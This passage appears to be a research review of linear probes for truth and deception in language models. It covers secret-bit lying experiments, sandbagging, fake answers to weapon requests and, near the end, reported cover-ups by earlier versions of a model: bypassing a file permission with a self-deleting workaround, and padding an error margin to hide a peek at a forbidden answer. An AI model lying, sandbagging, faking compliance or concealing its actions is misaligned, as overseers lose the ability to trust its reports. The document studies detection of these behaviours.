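| "Bats are blind", in a quiz | no | no | yes | – | yes | no |
| "Bissau is in Congo", for a model that has this city wrong | no | yes | no | – | yes | no |
| "Cats are reptiles", in a quiz about a story whose narrator thinks so, where the questions ask for real facts | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| "Paris is in Peru", after an instruction to answer falsely | no | no | no | – | no | yes |

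Truth and the model's own view are especially hard to tell apart. Anyone can check on a map that Bissau isn't in Congo, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) points out that nobody knows in advance how a given model would label the claim, or whether its training data mentioned the city. The labels used to fit a probe record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned.

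Researchers therefore need an independent way to establish a model's view, and they usually ask it. Von Klinski and colleagues ask the model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, and treat a consistent answer as its default belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, checks whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models pass more often. Both approaches assume that the model isn't already misleading the researcher.

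Some apparent errors by truth probes may be accurate readings of a model's mistaken beliefs. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) fitted probes on true and false statements and applied them to a model's own answers. The readouts helped predict whether the model would retract an answer, and the paper suggests that the probes track the model's judgement, which can be wrong. Such a probe would suit a developer who wants the model to be honest, but not one who wants it to get its facts right.

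### Why labelled truths may not reveal beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if language models have beliefs, a probe fitted on labelled statements may fail to find them. The probe is fitted to agree with the labels, so it could pick up any property that matches them. People can only label statements whose truth they know, and other people mostly accept those statements too. So a probe with perfect accuracy might be detecting what is commonly believed.

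Researchers can rule out the possibility that a direction tracks common opinion instead of truth by adding popular misconceptions to the data, such as "bats are blind", which many people believe but researchers can label as false. This doesn't help with claims nobody can label, where developers would most like to know what a model has worked out. Consistency checks don't rule it out either, because common opinion can pass many of them too.

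A researcher also can't settle what a model really thinks by finding the right prompt. Everything in a prompt, and everything left out of it, can influence the answer, so no wording shows what the model thinks independent of context. With people, researchers can also watch what they do with their money, but a language model mostly produces more text.

Tracking the truth can help a model predict text. A model that has to complete the record of a chemistry experiment will do better if it can work out what the chemicals do. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann accept that systems can often be expected to track truth as a means to other goals, and they say that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, likewise reject the argument that a model trained only to predict words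 can't represent the world. The clustering of falsehoods in news articles, which Ravfogel and colleagues measured, is one reason why tracking truth would improve prediction.

This reply makes it more likely that a model contains something belief-like for a probe to find. It doesn't show that any particular probe has found it, because tracking what other people think also helps with prediction. For example, predicting an astrologer's next sentence requires knowing what astrologers believe. One way to test whether a probe has found something belief-like is to apply the four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed. By those standards, results for large models are partly encouraging. Probes can be accurate, and steering along their directions reliably changes what the models do, but the readouts are only moderately coherent. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran a harder test, trying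 lie detectors on models trained to hold known hidden beliefs, and concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Probes that find the most prominent feature

Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, was meant to avoid the problem with labels by not using any. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this condition doesn't single out knowledge. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and let the probe output

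p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. A probe for even numbers of letters therefore has a total loss of 0.

Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing the probe's output p with 1 − p in both versions of each question leaves a slightly corrected, symmetrical form of the loss exactly the same. One can therefore produce any pattern of answers without changing this loss, by choosing which questions to reverse.

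The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could implement them or that training would find them. That depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, using probes meant to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of the unsupervised probes on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of them instead sorted the prompts by the added word, some with 100% accuracy.

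They then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and said that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. A plot of the activations showed two large groups, one for each opinion, each with a smaller division between positive and negative reviews. So the model still encoded the sentiment, but less prominently than the opinion.

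In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. Alice answered the worked examples correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never gave her view of the final text. On texts about companies, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes still gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

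In the film reviews, the probes may have detected matching words rather than Alice's opinion. Alice used the word "positive" or "negative", and each prompt then ended with one of those words as a candidate answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that a feature for whether the two words match would produce the same results. That explanation fits the company texts less easily, because Alice had given no opinion on the final text. Under either explanation, the probes weren't tracking the correct answer.

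These models are old, and in an instruction-tuned one the effect was as clear only after Alice repeated her opinion several times. The logical point doesn't depend on the model, though. Farquhar and colleagues expect the difficulty to remain even with more consistency conditions, because a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

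Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of those experiments, but labels can rule out a competing feature only if it disagrees with them somewhere in the data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a preprint by a single researcher, studies a case where truth and the expected answer always agree in the data used for fitting.

The prompt tells the model that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. This is the secret bit. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The task is to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model answers with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so that the bit doesn't always go with the same letter. Suppose the code is K for 1 and L for 0:

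| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer | Prescribed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A truth probe fit on these trials alone is therefore identical to a probe fit for the prescribed answer, because both use the same activations and labels. Nothing in the data can determine which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

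On rival trials, the two descriptions make opposite predictions. Suppose that two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 1 and 3, and two with a true bit of 0 score 2 and 4. As a truth probe, it ranks one of the four pairs correctly (3 above 2), so its AUROC is 0.25. The prescribed answers are the reverse of the true bits, so as a probe for the prescribed answer it ranks the other three pairs correctly and scores 0.75. This works for any set of scores:

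AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

By this identity, a truth probe that scores close to zero on a deceptive model is also a nearly perfect probe for the prescribed answer, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide the truth.

A small example shows how a probe can follow the prescribed answer. Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes the true bit and the second encodes the prescribed answer three times as strongly. The difference of means is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6) when fitted on ally trials alone, and (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0) when fitted on all four combinations of true bit and prescribed answer.

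| Trial | Activation | Score along (2, 6) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, true bit 1 | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Ally, true bit 0 | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Rival, true bit 1 | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Rival, true bit 0 | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

Both directions separate the ally trials perfectly, but (2, 6) ranks the rival trials backwards. Probes fitted only on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones in the same way, and Jayabahu compares this case to the two directions of Bürger and colleagues. In this comparison, the rival corresponds to "not", and the prescribed answer corresponds to the direction that reverses under negation.

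In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered every rival trial falsely. At the model's final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials across three separate training runs. A probe fitted on a mix of ally and rival trials, labelled with the true bit, scored 1.000 on the same test activations in all three runs, so a linear probe could still read the true bit. In one run, the ally-fitted probe also scored 1.000 at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, as one would expect if the prescribed answer grows more prominent as the model prepares to give it.

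Besides separating the labels, mixed fitting gave the probe about twice as many training examples, some of them from rival trials like those in the test. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so we can't credit the whole gap between 0.006 and 1.000 to separating the labels.

The probes fitted on ally trials don't always reverse. Llama and Mistral models trained on the same game learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the true bit was. On those models, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The model's other properties determine how a probe fitted on ally trials behaves elsewhere.

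### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or training stage and compare the scores, which can mislead. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 instructions about deceiving rivals, keeping the model's weights the same throughout. A single probe, fitted under one instruction and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 under the other 14. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which could be mistaken for evidence that some instructions reverse the model's representation of truth.

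For one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. A developer who validated these probes only on cases where the model is supposed to be truthful would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

Frozen probes aren't better in general, however. When Jayabahu applied frozen mixed-fit probes to a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit, one fell to 0.282, although a probe refitted on that version reached 1.000. A frozen probe can fail because its particular readout no longer works, even when refitting would find another linear readout that does.

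Using the probe with an AUROC of 0.006 as a training signal would reward lying to rivals, much as using the reversed "larger than" probe would reward falsehoods. Developers could avoid this by including labelled rival trials when fitting the probe, but only if they already had examples of the deception they wanted to remove.

### A readable bit that the model may not use

The prompt in the main experiment explicitly states the secret bit, so the mixed-fit probe might be reading a copy of the bit that the model has retained and might have little to do with belief.

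To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts in which the model has to infer the bit. One gives the lengths of two queues and a rule that the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. The numbers and the rule both vary, so the model needs both. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed-fit probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. But this model deceived only some of its rivals, and three attempts to train a model to deceive selectively about an inferred bit failed. The central result, a model that always deceives rivals while the truth remains perfectly readable, has so far been shown only for bits stated in the prompt.

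There is also little evidence that the model uses the information the mixed-fit probe detects. On the trained Gemma model, adding the probe's direction to the activations produced at most 2 truthful answers per 1,000 on rival trials where the true bit was 1. On the instructed Gemma model, the share of truthful answers on such trials ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 across steering strengths. With the ally-fitted direction, a far worse truth probe, it ranged from 0.161 to 0.929. These tests steered every trial the same way, so even the larger effect could be a general bias towards answering "1".

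### Instructions to answer falsely

Coinciding labels also limit what one can conclude from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). Long, Fu and colleagues asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False" after instructing them to be honest, to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly, or simply to assess it. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction, but only 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral 7B, however, still labelled 92% correctly when told to deceive.

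Long and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the answer each instruction called for, and the probes did well under all three. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model preserves the fact and that later layers change which answer it gives.

That may be right, but these probes can't establish it. Under the deceptive instruction, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed. Long and colleagues also fitted a separate probe for each instruction. Fitting a single probe to the data from all three instructions, once with the true labels and once with the prescribed answers, would show whether the activations contain both.

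They also found that, relative to the neutral prompt, the deceptive instruction changed the activations much more than the honest one did, mostly in the early to middle layers. Only the deceptive prompt contains words like "dishonest" and "incorrectly", so some of the change could come from the words themselves.

### Reversing one rival at a time

von Klinski and colleagues try to find out which rivals existing probes follow, by building test sets where one rival points the opposite way from truth.

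The prompt for plausibility contains worked examples answered incorrectly under a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so another false answer is more likely than a true one. The prompt for a character's belief gives the model a persona such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. The prompt for the expected answer tells the model to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, so the false answer "[11]" follows the formatting instruction and the correct answer "(13)" does not.

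Each of the eight earlier probes they tested failed on at least one of the three sets. They attribute this to the training data, where the prompt often reveals the label. If all the false answers follow an instruction to lie and all the true ones follow an instruction to be honest, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. For their main role-play test, they therefore put both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt.

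Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, fitted on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three tests. This is encouraging, but the tests cover only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of. The role-play data also can't separate truth from the model's own view, because the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant.

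### What earlier sentences do to the readout

Most truth probes read a statement on its own, but a model in use nearly always has other text in its context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how earlier sentences change a probe's readout. In one example, the premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. These premises should raise the probe's truth score for "December". An unrelated premise, or one with its letters replaced by random characters, should not change the score.

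They measured the unwanted effect as

|readout with irrelevant premise − readout with no premise| / size of the shift from the real premise

A value of 0 is ideal, and 1 means the irrelevant premise moves the readout as far as the relevant one. A logistic regression probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fitted without any premises, scored 1.04 for scrambled premises and 0.90 for unrelated ones. Its accuracy was 93%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Fitting a probe with real premises present reduced these scores to 0.52 and 0.58.

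A model could also either accept a premise because the text asserts it or rely on its own assessment. If the prompt labels "New York is in the northern hemisphere" incorrect, a model that accepts the label should become less confident about December, but one that relies on its own assessment should not. In the later layers of OLMo, an open model, the instruction-tuned version's readouts depended more on what the prompt asserted than the base version's did. Post-training may therefore shift a truth readout towards measuring what is true according to the conversation.

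In some of their data, the right answer depends entirely on the text the model is given. Another dataset describes a picture that the model can't see, such as four children playing in water, and asks whether the children are wet. A readout that follows the description is correct here, but the same readout would also follow a user's false claims about the world.

Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the premises. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they moved the premises' activations towards false and measured the readout for the conclusion. By this readout, conclusions that follow from the premises became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones became more probable. A premise's position along the direction therefore influences the positions of later sentences, which wouldn't happen if the direction were only a passive correlate. But they measured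 the effect with the same direction they had used for the intervention, so the result doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

### Statements a model cannot judge

"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is about two places that don't exist. A model can't have learned whether it is true, but an ordinary truth probe still scores it somewhere between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including thousands with invented names.

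They gave the ordinary probes a way to abstain by using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn a score into a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or neither, they counted the statement as one the model couldn't judge. Even so, the probes often confidently labelled invented statements true or false. The guarantee only covers statements similar to the held-out ones, and an unfamiliar statement can still get an extreme score.

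Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe with three parts, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or unjudgeable) from the rest. The probe reads every token in the statement, not just the last. It classified the statements better than the ordinary probes and kept more of its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. In steering tests, its direction for "true" also had a larger specific effect on the model's predictions than the difference-of-means direction did (0.44 against 0.16 on their standardised scale).

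Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal besides true and false, and that truth and falsehood aren't opposites, since the cosine between their directions is well above −1. The fitting method could explain some of this. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), so that true and false are exact opposites. The difference of means between true statements and the rest is (1.5, −0.5), and for false statements it is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine between these two directions is −0.8, because both also have to point away from the invented statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a different fitting method, but it also has to separate each kind of statement from the other two.

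The third signal may also have a simpler explanation, since words like "Staakess" are rare strings of letters, and a probe could be detecting that rarity rather than the model's lack of a view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that the invented names need further validation as stand-ins for ignorance, and suggest using real events from after a model's training. Such a test would matter for any reward based on a truth readout, because if a claim about an unknown event scored as true, training would reinforce making up similar claims.

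## Honesty and lying

Honesty, unlike truth, depends on whether a speaker believes what they assert. An astronomer who believed and taught in 1400 that the sun circles the earth was wrong but honest. A readout of honesty therefore has to detect whether a model's assertion matches its own view, even if that view is mistaken.

### What counts as a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying. The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by bad luck the comrade is there. By this definition the prisoner lied, even though his statement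 was true.

Philosophers have objected to each of these conditions. Some would count silence as a lie if the speaker means it to mislead, and others insist that a lie must be false. The most important dispute is about the intention to deceive. A witness who fears the defendant may give false testimony without wanting anyone to believe it, and several philosophers hold that he is still lying. The philosophy paper *Lying and Deception* considers the fallback position that the traditional definition still captures the lies philosophers mostly care about. Another proposal is that a liar must assert the statement, which on some accounts means inviting the listener to trust it. An actor's lines in a play would then never be lies, even if the actor used them to deceive the audience.

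AI researchers tend to use a simpler definition. Von Klinski and colleagues cite one under which an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false". This definition doesn't require establishing what a model intends, which nobody can yet do reliably. Read literally, though, it would also count writing a novel as lying.

### Six hard cases

Deception is broader than lying, because a speaker can also mislead with a true statement. The table below shows what ideal readouts would give in six cases. The truth readout shows whether the model represents the literal sentence as true, since a probe can only read information the model contains. The deception readout should respond whenever the model tries to make someone believe something it represents as false.

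| Case | Example | A lie, by the traditional definition? | Ideal truth readout | Ideal deception readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A model that has the city wrong says that Bissau is in Congo. | no | true | honest |
| Misleading truth | Asked if a used car has faults, a model that knows the gearbox is failing says, "It passed its inspection in May." | no | true | deceptive |
| Fiction | A story the user asked for says that a dragon guards the bank. | no | false | honest |
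| Role play on request | The user asks the model to play a flat-earther, and it says that the earth is flat. | no | false | honest |
| Flattery | The user says that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the model agrees although it knows better. | yes | false | deceptive |
| Avoiding harm | The user asks how to make a nerve agent, and the model gives steps it knows will fail. | yes | false | deceptive |

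A truth probe used as a deception detector would miss the misleading truth and flag the story and the role play. It ought to catch the flattery, but Ying and colleagues found that probes fitted on facts barely detected such lies in chat models.

Whether a false statement made in a role is a lie depends on whether the user knows about the role. A user who asked for a flat-earther isn't deceived, but a user who doesn't know that a company has given the model a persona might be. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question by calling any answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They do this for safety, because users see the same false content whatever produced it. That definition makes sense for a misinformation filter, but using it as a training penalty would punish a model for doing what the user asked.

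Whether the last case is a lie is also disputed. On the traditional definition, telling the Gestapo a falsehood about where a Jew is hiding is a lie, even if it is the right thing to do. But Kant held that a robbery victim who says "I have no money" isn't lying, because the thief has no right to the truth, and a user who wants a nerve agent resembles the thief. A deception readout doesn't depend on the answer, because on either view the model is trying to make the user believe something it takes to be false.

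### Pairs of instructions

To fit a deception probe, researchers need examples that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. Zou and colleagues introduced an influential method in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They put the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful, then subtracted the model's activations in one case from those in the other. They extracted a single direction from these differences using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most.

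Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned this into a deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They used nearly the same data, changed "untruthful" to "dishonest", and fitted a logistic regression to the activations at each token of the statement. They inserted each statement as if the model had said it, after a prompt telling it to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person.

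They also leave out the last five tokens of each statement. For example, the probe is given "The blue whale is the" without the words that state whether the whale is the largest or the smallest mammal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true, so it must learn from how the instruction changed the model's state.

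The statement is the same in both halves of a pair, so subtraction removes most of its content. Roughly, what remains is

activation after "dishonest" − activation after "honest" = intent to deceive + wording of the instruction + role being played

All three parts change together in every pair, so adding more facts can't separate them. No training example contains a lie the model chose to tell, because the label records only which instruction came first.

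The probe was fitted on sentences about whales, but it worked far outside its training data. Jayabahu reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new strategic deception scenarios, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on safety tests (sandbagging).

It also raised false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues report that it sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and that Parrack and colleagues later found it often flagged harmless fiction and role play. They also cite a 2024 test by Levy, in which classifiers built on the data from Zou and colleagues seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, including both lying and writing science fiction. A detector can have a high AUROC despite such false alarms, because the score depends on which honest answers the researchers include. If none of them is a story, false alarms on stories don't lower the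 score.

### Deception, obedience or role play

Von Klinski and colleagues tested several of these probes on Llama 3.3 70B in settings that separate the three parts of the difference. The scores are AUROCs, which measure how well each probe ranks correct answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe's training data | Correct answers as assistant, false ones in persona | Both answers after the persona prompt | Correct answer breaks a formatting rule |
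|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Elementary facts and answers that conflict with an instruction (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When correct and false answers both follow the persona prompt, detecting the prompt no longer helps, and the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues falls slightly below chance. This may not be a failure if the probe measures intent. The researchers inserted the correct answers after a prompt under which the model would have said something false, so a probe that measures whether the model is disposed to say false things in this context should score both answers about the same.

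In the table's last column, which shows the square-bracket test described earlier, all three older probes rank the wrong but obedient answer as more honest most of the time. This result is harder to excuse. The probes seem to treat disobedience as dishonesty. They could plausibly have learned this because post-training teaches models to be honest, so a dishonest answer is usually also a disobedient one.

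An example from Natarajan and colleagues supports this. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, even by leaving information out, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about the software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answers truthfully, but the standard instruction-pair probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to telling the truth in a role that calls for a lie. They fitted another probe using an instruction to state the opposite of the facts, and it classified the same answer as honest.

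They argue that instruction-pair probes measure intent rather than content. To find out what affects performance most, they fitted 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer. But the instruction would also explain most of the variation if the probes were responding to its wording rather than to intent. The percentages also depend on how widely they varied each factor, and they tried only three layers.

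### Different probes for different deceptions

A more specific instruction than "be dishonest" might give a better probe. Natarajan and colleagues took 16 types of deception from a taxonomy published in 1991, including white lies, evasion, concealment and hoaxes. A language model wrote an honest and a dishonest instruction for each type. For concealment, the honest instruction is to be open about the basis for claims, and the dishonest one is to hide how the model knows things. Natarajan and colleagues fitted a separate probe with each pair of instructions and tested the probes on ten datasets of answers that Gemma 2 9B had written itself.

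The standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on held-out examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the type-specific probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The gains were very uneven:

| Dataset | Standard probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a false claim in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
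| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about well-known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The standard probe performed close to chance on sandbagging, one of the scenarios in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported scores above 0.96. So a probe's results may not carry over to another model, even for the same kind of deception.

The scores for the best type-specific probes are inflated because the researchers chose those probes on the same data they used to score them. With 16 noisy probes, the top one will score well even if none is really better than the others. To check for this, the researchers split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half, and ranked all the probes again on the other. The same probe came first in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also generated new examples of each type of deception. The matching probe ranked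 in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it scored higher than the standard probe for 12. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but not reliably.

The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies mostly measure one thing, since their scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 across all the test answers. The 16 types of deception fell into four groups, one of which contained only made-up sources. These results don't show that the model has 16 concepts of deception, and Natarajan and colleagues accept that the probes partly share a general signal of deceptive intent.

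The study also doesn't rule out a single good probe, since each of its probes learned from one pair of instructions and a wider mixture might do better. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean tests became very fragile when the data changed. Training on varied styles brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen, in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. This suggests that narrow training data caused much of the fragility. But a change in the style of a deceptive answer is smaller than a change from white lies to sandbagging, and a probe trained on many types of deception could still be adding up separate signals.

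### Fake answers to dangerous questions

Honesty can conflict with harmlessness. A model asked how to make a chemical weapon can refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by writing instructions that won't work. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, gave more than 80 models an explicit choice among these options, with an example of each. Many of the models preferred to pretend to comply. The tendency varied even within families of models, and the researchers found no clear cause. It wasn't reliably related to general capability, or to how often the models lied on a standard honesty test.

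When they instructed models to produce such fakes, the fakes fooled every automated judge they tried. One model described how to synthesise "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists. A judge that reads only the answer needs enough knowledge of chemistry to recognise the fake, whereas a deception probe might detect that the model internally represents the recipe as useless.

Panfilov and colleagues fitted probes on the instruction pairs from Zou and colleagues and applied them to three models with about 32 billion parameters. The probes flagged between 99.6% and 100% of the fake answers, and between 0.5% and 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests. In everyday use, most flagged answers could still be honest. If one answer in every 1,000 were fake, a probe with a 2.5% false-positive rate, the figure for the model QwQ-32B, would flag about 25 honest answers for each fake one. The comparison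 also doesn't isolate deception, because the fake answers, unlike the ordinary ones, concern dangerous topics and follow an instruction to deceive.

A mathematical test removes both differences. The researchers took harmless school maths problems that a model could solve and gave it versions with harmful themes. A system prompt told the model to answer harmful questions with deliberate errors, but it sometimes solved the problem correctly instead. Since every problem has a harmful theme and comes with the same instruction, neither can be used to tell which answers are deceptive.

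A probe's F1 score is high only if it catches most of the wrong answers and most of the answers it flags are wrong. The score reached 96% for QwQ-32B, 80% and 73% for two other models of about that size, but only 8% for the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters. These figures are for whichever layer worked best, so they somewhat overstate how well the probes work.

The probe's direction seemed to affect the model's answers, since steering QwQ-32B along it changed the share of deliberately wrong answers to as little as 5% or as much as 96%. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to answer harmful maths wrongly without any instruction, and the probe still separated deceptive answers from honest ones. This is better evidence than the instruction pairs that the probe detects something beyond the instruction.

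But the deception may not have been well hidden. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probe averages its score over both the reasoning and the answer. GPT-5, reading only the text, matched the probe's 96% on QwQ-32B, probably because QwQ-32B had written down its plan to deceive. Panfilov and colleagues also report that probes "collapse" on models whose written reasoning is unfaithful, which are the models where a developer would need probes most.

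Faking harmful answers has some appeal as a defence, because attackers can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. Panfilov and colleagues still advise against encouraging it, since the habit could spread to harmless requests. When an attack succeeded on a model with an ordinary safety prompt, the probe classified the harmful answers as honest. A reward that only penalised deception detected by the probe would therefore rank a working recipe above a fake one. To favour refusal over both, the reward would also have to measure harm.

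### Why the labels are uncertain

To label an answer as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model believed and, by most definitions, what it intended. Researchers can't observe either, so they use an observable proxy.

The easiest substitute is the instruction the model was given, but models don't always obey instructions. In the maths test, labelling by instruction would have counted every correct solution as deception. Another substitute is whether the answer is false. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, trains its probes with falsehoods as the positive cases. This approach needs a way to exclude honest errors, and it leaves out misleading truths.

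Comparing a model's answer with its answers elsewhere comes closer to measuring belief. Panfilov and colleagues did this by checking that the model could solve the harmless version of each problem. But a strange rewording can still confuse a small model. If some of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, the probe was right not to flag them, and its 8% score is partly due to mistakes being labeled as lies. We can't tell how much without knowing what the model intended.

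Another approach is to ask the model about its own deception and use the resulting activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe that reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried a simpler method, taking the difference in activations between answering "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?". They reversed the expected orientation of this direction because of how it performed in their tests. Von Klinski and colleagues kept the reversed orientation and got an AUROC of 0.196 on their persona answers, where the expected orientation would have done better, so the wording of the question evidently doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to deception.

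### Readouts from frontier models

Commercial developers have begun to report evidence of deception from inside their models in the system cards they publish with new releases. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview relies mainly on features, which are directions that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, finds without labels. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it. The card also uses an activation verbalizer, which turns an activation into a plain-English description, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*.

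The card describes two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version. In one of the cover-ups, the model lacked permission to edit some files, found a way around the restriction, and designed its workaround to delete itself afterwards. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed actions were active while the model wrote the code.

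In the other case, the model ran a search that was too broad and accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look at. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. After it saw the answer, features for cheating became active. Features for avoiding suspicion followed when it widened its stated margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". A single label for the whole episode would not have shown that it began as an accident and became a deception.

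These readouts fit the events well, but they come from two transcripts that already showed a cover-up, and in the second the model also reasoned about suspicion in its visible text. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often the method misses deception or raises false alarms. *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the card, describes a broader check in which Anthropic sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those where features for deception and other concerns were in the top 1% of their range. This kind of cut-off flags some transcripts however honest the model is, so the check can help find transcripts worth reading, but it doesn't measure how often the model deceives.

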